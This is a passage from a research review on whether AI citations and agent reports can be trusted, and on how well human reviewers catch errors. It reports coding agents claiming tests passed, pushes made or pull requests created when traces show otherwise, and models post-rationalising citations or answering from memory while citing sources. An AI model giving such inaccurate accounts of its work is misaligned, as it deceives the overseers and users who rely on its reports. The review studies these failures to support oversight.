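The report gets its high score even though it does not support the statement, because the figure in the correct column is $298 million. A search for supporting passages could find nothing here, while the deletion method directs the reviewer to the table the model misread.

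Cohen-Wang and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B to verify its own answers. It was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given everything. But the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models.

### Tests of citation faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. For each question, the model received five passages, and the citations were written by the model itself rather than by a separate program afterward. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The model should not cite a passage for a stray phrase without any factual context.

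The model cited the passage containing the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was picked at random. It did so in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, and it had no control to measure how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

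Adding the words to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before led the model to cite that passage for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate in this condition is zero by design, because removing the added words restores the original prompt.

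The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers, but it did so in 100% of answers without the added words, so the high rate does not by itself show post-rationalisation. Counting only citations attached to the right claim gave a rate of 11% to 20%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

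A moved citation shows that wording can determine where a citation goes, but the model may have relied on something else for the answer. The altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may just be pointing to where they appear. The claim by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised is therefore stronger than their design can support.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested reliance on the retrieved passages more directly. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeats the original value must have it from memory. Six open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation.

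Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The largest has only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems. The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. Models apparently rely on memory more when a passage looks implausible than when it looks ordinary.

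Abbas and colleagues then looked for ways to detect the claims from memory without changing any passages. They measured how often each method ranked a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, where 50% is guessing. A classifier that judges whether a passage supports a claim averaged 51%, which they attribute to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation fits ordinary use, but in this test the altered passages contradicted every claim from memory. A competent support check should have caught those claims, so the result shows that the classifier is weak.

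ContextCite also scored 51% on the one model it was tested on. Judging by the last column of the table above, this may be because deleting a passage changes little if the model would have produced the figure anyway, whether or not it read the figure in that passage.

### How often cited sources support the statement

Checking whether a source supports a statement is easier than checking whether the model used that source, because it requires only the statement and the source. The usual baseline is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023). According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the citations fully supported roughly half of the sentences that AI search products generated.

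Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, reached very different figures. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. An AI model made these judgements, and human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

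Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September. Their classifier found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. It was stricter than the human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation.

This doesn't mean that the product got worse between April and September. Half of the trending searches were about sports, where many claims are simple facts such as a date or a score, while the health questions were long and often complicated. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the statement being checked. The choice of checker matters too, but it can't explain the whole difference, because an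 earlier evaluation with the same classifier as the health audit found 67% support on other questions.

In the health audit, citation support had no relation to how well an overview scored against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without any sources scored about the same as those with sources. The score covers a whole answer, and 89% of the points lost on accuracy were for missing content, so an overview can have support for every sentence and still lose points for leaving out a warning that a patient needs. The result therefore doesn't show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones.

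Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports, have a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A reviewer who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right.

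Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which allowed longer searches, reduced the share of claims supported by their citations from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These models are now several generations old. The scoring may be too harsh, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

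Other audits give figures on both sides of this range. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three open models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A 2025 benchmark found much higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Partial support could account for much of the spread, because counting it as a success would raise the biomedical figure from 37% to 84%. A support rate means little unless the reader knows how partial support was counted, what type of question was asked and which pages the checker could read.

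A statement can be true even if its citation is missing or wrong. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia in which several agents pass information to an orchestrator that assembles the report. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. In about 31% of those cases, its inputs did not support the statement. In the rest, the inputs supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the input itself had no citation. A reviewer who saw only the report might reject these supported statements, but could find the material behind them with the trace. The analysis covered 20 research tasks, and its automatic labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences, so the split is approximate.

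### An agent's report and its trace

A coding agent usually finishes with a message describing what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the traces in a collection of 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls.

In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the trace showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the trace showed file edits and a status check and no push. A third said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected an existing automated test run. A reviewer who saw only these messages would have no reason to doubt them.

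The study does not establish how common such claims are. An AI model compared claims with the trace and classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. But a person who coded 99 of the model's judgements by hand agreed with only 56% of them, not much better than chance. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. It accepted 37 claims for which the person found no matching action, and rejected 7 that the person accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

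The main finding is that reports left out most of the actions in the trace, referring to only 9.4% of them on average. This mostly reflects how short the reports were relative to the sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Because the method linked each claim to at most one action, even a perfect report of that length could cover only 7%. A sentence such as "I updated the login code" might fairly describe ten edits but would count as covering one.

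Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An incomplete report therefore gives a reviewer little warning of problems.

The study also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the trace. If agents describe what they meant to do, reviewers should be most careful when the work departed from the plan. However, part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, which compares how much of the report's sequence of actions also appears in the plan and in the trace. When the trace contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the trace, so the report cannot be closer to the plan. Some increase in resemblance to the plan would therefore appear even if agents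 wrote their reports the same way every time.

### What a reviewer can infer

Each kind of link answers a different question, even when the check succeeds.

| What the reviewer finds | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The source cited by the model backs the statement | The statement has support | Whether the model used the source |
| A later search finds a passage that backs it | The collection contains support | How the model produced the statement |
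| Software finds the quote in the source | The quotation is real | Whether it means the same in context and backs the statement |
| Deleting a source makes the statement much less likely | The statement depends on that source | Whether the source backs it |
| Deleting a source changes little | The model could make the statement without it | Whether the model used it anyway |
| The trace shows that the agent opened a document | The document was available to the agent | Whether it affected the answer |

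Often a reviewer only needs to know that the evidence supports the model's answer. If a reliable filing gives nine-month profit as $298 million, the reviewer can accept that figure whether the model read it there or remembered it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually used the evidence shown, matters when the requirement is about how the model reached its answer, as with the hospital agent's potassium lookup.

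Whether the model used the cited page also affects how much a supporting passage should reassure the reviewer. Suppose that each of ten retrieved pages has a 5% chance of supporting a particular wrong statement, independently of the others. If the model picks a page first and cites it regardless of its content, the page will support the wrong statement 5% of the time. If the model writes the statement first and then looks for a page that supports it, it will find at least one 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A supporting citation looks the same to the reviewer in both cases. Reading the other nine pages would often reveal the disagreement, but a display that shows only the cited page omits them.

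## Experiments with people checking answers against sources

In several experiments, people reviewed a mix of right and wrong AI answers, and researchers varied the evidence they could see with each answer. An experiment can measure the effect of showing evidence on review only if some participants see the answer alone. Otherwise, it can only compare kinds of evidence.

### An article, three passages or an explanation

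The experiment by Irons and colleagues had no output-only group, but it gives the clearest comparison between forms of evidence. The 162 participants were members of the public in the United States. Each judged 15 answers that a model had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong ones too, which made up 30% of the answers on average. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut nest predation among capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose 35% and sightings of predators fell 70%.

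Participants clicked a button next to each answer to see the supporting material. One group of 54 could read and search the full article. Another 54 saw only three paragraphs from it, which a keyword search had matched to the answer. The remaining 54 saw only a model's explanation.

| Supporting material | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Catch rate (derived) | False alarm rate (derived) | Discrimination (derived) |
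|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 65 points |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 65 points |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 39 points |

Irons and colleagues reported the times, the accuracy and the share of answers accepted. The times cover only the answers that participants judged correctly. The last three columns are approximate rates calculated from the reported figures.

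Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong (0.3 here), *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Participants accept the correct answers they don't reject and the wrong answers they miss, so the share they accept is

*P* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*).

A verdict is accurate if it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so accuracy is

*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *c*.

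Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *f* and leaves *A* − *P* = *e*(2*c* − 1), which gives

*c* = ½(1 + (*A* − *P*)/*e*).

For the explanation group, *A* − *P* is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *c* is ½(1 − 0.19), or about 40%. Putting *c* back into the equation for *A* gives the false alarm rate.

The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The actual share could differ because 30% was an average and the researchers excluded some responses, but any share from 27% to 33% would change the catch rates by less than four percentage points. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on the wrong answers alone and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than each of the other two.

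This difference is hard to see in the overall accuracy figures because most of the answers were correct. Out of 100 answers, people reading explanations would miss about 18 of the 30 errors and reject only one correct answer, for a total of 19 mistakes. People with the full article would miss 8 errors and reject 6 correct answers, for a total of 14. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, even though the explanation group missed more than twice as many errors. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and the derived rates stayed the same, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for the passages, but would still miss 60% of the errors.

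People's catch rate was seven points higher with the passages than with the full article, but their false alarm rate was also seven points higher, so the passages made them more suspicious without making errors easier to recognise. The passages clearly improved speed, saving 13 seconds per answer without making people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Participants' confidence did not reflect these differences, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. The explanation group trusted the AI system that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passages group. But the three groups trusted their supporting material about equally.

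The differences came mainly from answers that draw on several parts of an article. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy did not depend on the supporting material. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the recommended actions, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. On these answers, the explanation group accepted more than the full-article group, and the passage group accepted fewer. Three paragraphs may not contain every item in a list, and people who can't find an item may reject the whole answer. Irons and colleagues decided on this analysis after the main results, so later studies should test its findings.

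The instructions may have made participants trust the explanations too much. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to justify the answer. Participants might have discounted the explanations if they had known that they were written to argue for one side. However, the model sometimes ignored its prompt and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations, so the 40% includes some errors that the explanation pointed out.

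The lack of an output-only group matters most in this experiment. It is hard to know without the article whether a study took place in Scotland or Alberta, so people who saw only the answers might have caught fewer than 40% of the errors. Explanations were much worse than passages, but they may still have been better than showing only the answers.

### Source links compared with the answer alone

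Kim and colleagues did include output-only review. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response was an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three web links, or both. The paper reports how often people agreed with Theta, so the catch rates and false alarm rates below are 100% minus the agreement rates.

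| What the response contained | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22% | 33% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 17% | 22% | −5 points |
| Answer and links | 32% | 27% | +5 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 23% | 20% | +3 points |

People who saw only the answer did worse than they would have by guessing, because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions usually looked more plausible than the right one. In ordinary review, wrong answers would look odd more often, so people who saw only the answer would do better.

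Adding links to a bare answer raised the catch rate by 10 points and lowered the false alarm rate by 6 points. Greater suspicion cannot explain this result, because it would have raised both rates. This is the best direct evidence among these experiments that showing sources helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the effect is small, and people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The links also all led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many of the citations in the audits of AI search products.

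Explanations made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. In the table, discrimination is 6 points higher with an explanation than with the answer alone. But Kim and colleagues reported a significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers only for links, not for explanations. Adding an explanation to the links lowered the catch rate from 32% to 23%.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared showing readers evidence with showing them none, for claims that an AI system had calculated from data. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's visitors leave after adding items to their cart but before checking out. This could mean 31.3% of all visitors or of only those who put something in the cart. In the researchers' system, readers can hover over the number to see how the chatbot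 calculated it. In this example, the chatbot had selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3% of them added an item and 36% checked out, and subtracted the second percentage from the first.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants saw claims about website visits with no explanation, with the computer code behind them, or with cited steps showing the calculation. In one experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with cited steps than with no explanation. The other included planted errors, and people rated the wrong claims as less accurate with cited steps than with code or no explanation. The code also contained the calculation, but only readers who could program could follow it, and they often had to piece a number together from several fragments.

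These results fit those for links. Evidence raised belief in correct claims and lowered it in wrong ones. But the two effects come from separate experiments with different tasks. In one, participants read new findings from a chatbot, and in the other, they reviewed the output of a fact-checking tool. Participants also rated accuracy on a scale rather than accepting or rejecting claims, so the ratings don't measure how many errors they would catch.

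### How often people open the evidence

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on every question that had links. Kim and colleagues split the results by whether people clicked, which gives these rates:

| Situation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 20% | 27% | −8 points |
| Links offered, none opened | 24% | 25% | −1 point |
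| Links offered, at least one opened | 37% | 18% | +19 points |

People who opened a link did much better, though some may have clicked because they already doubted the answer. They also spent nearly twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. People who ignored the links caught wrong answers at a rate about 5 points higher than people who had no links. This difference accounts for nearly half of the total gain in the catch rate, because three-quarters of the responses with links fell into the group that ignored them. Perhaps the links reminded people that they could doubt the answer, or the web addresses alone were informative. A difference of this size could also be due to chance.

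In a smaller study, the same researchers watched 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and talked through their reasoning. Participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted the answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources. Across the study, when ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its sources, they avoided the error seven times and repeated it four times. People who know they are being watched may check more than they would at work, so the 64% is probably too high for ordinary use.

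Warren and colleagues found a similar level of reading without watching participants, 64% of whom opened both documents in the task window for every claim. They did so even though the researchers had redesigned the task after people in a pilot concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system. In the new version, participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI system's prediction or do more research, rather than whether the claim was true.

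Participants used the system's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. If a decision to do more research counts as a rejection, the catch rate was 64%, the false alarm rate was 27% and discrimination was 38 points. These results are far better than those with Theta, but the experiment had no output-only group, so it doesn't show that putting evidence in the window caused the improvement. The claims were also different, and unsure participants could ask for more research, while Theta's users had to choose one of two answers.

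A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict and its certainty. The others also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The system judged this claim false, and the explanation of the verdict cited a statement in one document that a windmill on a good site could do so within three years.

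Explanations made people less likely to read the documents. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. But discrimination was almost the same in all three groups, between 37 and 39 points. The explanations quoted the passages they relied on, so they may have given people enough of the documents' content to replace some of the reading. Much of the extra reading without explanations may also have been too superficial to affect people's verdicts.

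People also relied on the system's certainty, which could not help them because the researchers had chosen claims on which the system was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. The documents had no author or publisher names, and some people guessed at their reliability from details such as the use of statistics. Opening the documents evidently doesn't ensure that people judge the evidence on its content.

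### Trust ratings and corrections

Citations might also make people more willing to believe an answer without reading the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. An output-only group saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Depending on the participant, the citations were either links to pages that a web search had matched to the answer or random links from other people's questions.

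Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations add 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracts 0.27, so trust is only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. Individual ratings varied by more than two points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that citations increase trust when they match the answer is much stronger.

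People could check a citation by hovering over its number, which revealed the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. But finding an irrelevant link did not lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers. So a bad citation may do little to reduce trust in a system, even among the few people who notice it.

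The experiment has the right comparison group for measuring the effect of evidence, but the researchers did not record which of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The results therefore can't show whether higher trust would be warranted or whether people detected errors.

PaperTrail, a tool by Martin-Boyle and colleagues that matches each claim in an answer to claims in research papers, had the opposite effect on trust. 26 NASA researchers each edited two model-written drafts about four papers on missions to Mars. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other. Clicking an ordinary citation also displayed the exact source text, so the study compares two forms of evidence and has no output-only group.

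Average trust in the model fell from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail, but people edited the model's draft about as much with either one. On a scale of how much of the draft survived, where 1 means it was left unchanged, the average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. People who trusted the model more changed less of its draft when using ordinary citations, but trust and editing were unrelated with PaperTrail.

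Time pressure is one likely reason. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft, the system was slow, and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages each. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." People also found PaperTrail harder to use than ordinary citations.

The lower trust may not have been a response to errors either. When an answer leaves out a relevant claim from the papers, PaperTrail shows that claim on a red card. A short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain, so red cards would appear next to good answers too. Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so a person who removed one serious error would look almost the same as a person who changed nothing. The study shows that more detailed evidence can lower trust without leading to more editing, but not whether the editing got better or worse.

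*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a tool that shows readers an excerpt from a cited source and lets them expand the excerpt's own citations without leaving the answer. People who used it revised a model's claims substantially better than people who could chat with a model about the papers, with about the same effort. Again, no group saw only the model's output. The simpler display may explain why the results differed from PaperTrail's, but the two studies also used different comparison tools, and only *Attribution Gradients* measured the quality of the revisions.

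### When explanations are worth having

Results for explanations differed across the studies. People who saw explanations caught far fewer errors in the experiment with animal articles and somewhat fewer in the one with Theta, but explanations made no measurable difference for people who had two documents in the window.

An earlier experiment supports the more pessimistic results. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check whether claims were true. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than people who read search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false, reduced over-reliance but was not significantly better than giving them search results. Showing search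 results with an explanation was no better than showing search results alone. None of these four conditions showed people just the model's verdict, so the experiment compares forms of help only with one another. With about 16 people in each condition, it could also have missed moderate differences.

Who wrote the supporting text seems to explain much of the disagreement. A passage from an article was written before the model answered, by someone with no reason to agree with the model. If the answer is wrong, the passage will often contradict it or fail to mention it. The model writes an explanation to fit its answer, so the explanation for a wrong answer can be just as convincing as the explanation for a right one. This would explain why people who saw only an explanation caught few errors.

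The explanations in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were also written by a model, but they quoted specific parts of documents that people could open with one click. People could compare the explanation with the evidence, and some wrote that they had spotted errors in the system's logic this way. Web links also allow this comparison, but they take more effort to follow, so the cost-of-checking model predicts that fewer people will open them, especially if an explanation has already satisfied them. In the experiment with Theta, people opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation (24% compared with 28%), though this difference was not significant.

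An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. Theta's wrong response to the question about Brazil was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones, so they usually accepted the answer even when the numbers needed to find the error were on the screen. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted themselves, so it is unknown how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct answer.

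Explanations also have advantages. In the experiment with Theta, people accepted 78% of correct answers with an explanation and 67% without one. In the experiment with animal articles, reviews with explanations were the fastest and had the fewest false alarms. Whether these advantages outweigh the missed errors depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

As a rough estimate from the derived rates, replacing the full article with explanations would save about 34 minutes per 100 answers in that experiment and avoid 5 false alarms, but let through 10 more errors. If false alarms do no harm, the explanations are worth using only if a missed error does less harm than losing 3.4 minutes of reviewing time, which would be true of few errors in a medical or legal dataset.

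Explanations compare better with the full article as the model improves. If 5% of answers were wrong, explanations would let through fewer than 2 extra errors per 100 answers for the same saving in time. The full article would then be worthwhile only if preventing a missed error were worth more than about 20 minutes of reviewers' time. This assumes that reviewers would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, which is optimistic if they come to expect correct answers. The three passages are a strong alternative in either case, because reviewers took only 8 seconds longer per answer than with explanations and caught twice the share of errors. Their weakness was false alarms, which would make up most of the rejections if only 5% of answers were wrong.

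## Experiments with people reviewing what an agent did

The record of an agent's work is a different kind of evidence from an article or a filing. An article exists before the agent starts, and one passage in it often settles the question. The agent's record is chronological and includes wrong turns as well as the steps that led to the answer. Most displays also mix tool results with the agent's own commentary. A reviewer has to find the steps that matter and distinguish lines that record what happened from those that are only the agent's description of it.

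In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked an agent to put a pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart, and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers reviewed 96 runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 (25%) were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts. An agent's closing report is shorter to read, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that such reports leave out most of the actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that an agent's displayed reasoning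 helps people only when they can keep up with it. One interviewee worried that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

In all the agent experiments below, every participant could see at least some of the agent's process or test its work. The experiments therefore compare ways of showing the evidence, and don't measure how much better people do with evidence than with the output alone.

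### Errors missed with the standard display

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and runs code. Its standard display lists the planned steps, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions, with screenshots alongside.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The tasks were to order a pizza, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12. These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

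In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers did not count it as an error.

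Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the log only if the result seemed odd. Neither approach will reveal an estimated price that looks normal. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to fix them, so they don't measure how often people caught mistakes.

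### Three ways to summarise a run

The second study did measure how many wrong answers people caught. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were right. They used three kinds of summary:

- a flowchart of the main actions
- a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases as citations
- a checklist of the requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

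Clicking on an item brought up annotated screenshots, and the standard display was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers misjudged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Participants could also answer that they did not have enough information, and the researchers counted this answer as correct for some tasks.

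Each summary had its own three tasks, so the checklist may look much better than the flowchart because its errors were easier to find. The top and bottom rows differ by six answers, which could be due to chance alone. People using the checklist also took a third longer and went back to the original log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary). The extra reading may explain some of the improvement.

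### Why a sensible process is convincing

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the main reason they gave was that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

Steps that look reasonable are some evidence that the answer is right, but weak evidence if most wrong runs also look reasonable. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, and the steps look reasonable in 95% of correct runs and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps then lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to 28%.

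The errors in the first study were of this kind. A careful person would also visit the aquarium's website, collect the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. Estimating one of the prices doesn't change those steps. In the recipe task, most of the wrong runs failed because the agent did not scroll down to the relevant section, and a missing action is easy to overlook in a list of actions. Some participants compared the agent's steps with what they would have done themselves, which tests the plan, but the plan was usually fine.

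A requirement list replaces one broad question about the process with several narrower ones, such as whether the agent limited its search for train tickets to the right day. It can also show that the agent failed to find something. The list of assumptions adds choices that may never appear as steps, such as where the agent assumed the family lives.

However, the researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed it as met. A list made this way for the pizza order would have had a tick beside all three items. A link from the incorrect tick to a screenshot of the cart would let a reviewer find the mistake, but only if the reviewer followed the link and counted the items in the cart.

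### Faster reviews and more confidence

The third study tested a requirement list with such links. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. They used the standard display for four answers and a new display for the other four. The new display kept the full log, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and listed the assumptions. Clicking on an item took participants to the relevant part of the log or screenshot.

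| Result | Standard display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

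The derived rows combine the accuracy figures with the paper's breakdown of confidence ratings. In these rows, the catch rate was 54% with each display, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, with a correction for small samples. In the last row, the averages are 1.18 points apart and the spread is about 1.35 points, which gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

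The large *g* rests on only 11 missed errors with each display. Its interval only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats the 22 ratings as independent even though they came from at most 12 people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out an important effect in either direction. Reviewers caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, but even if every judgement were independent, those counts would be compatible with a true difference in catch rate of up to about 28 percentage points either way.

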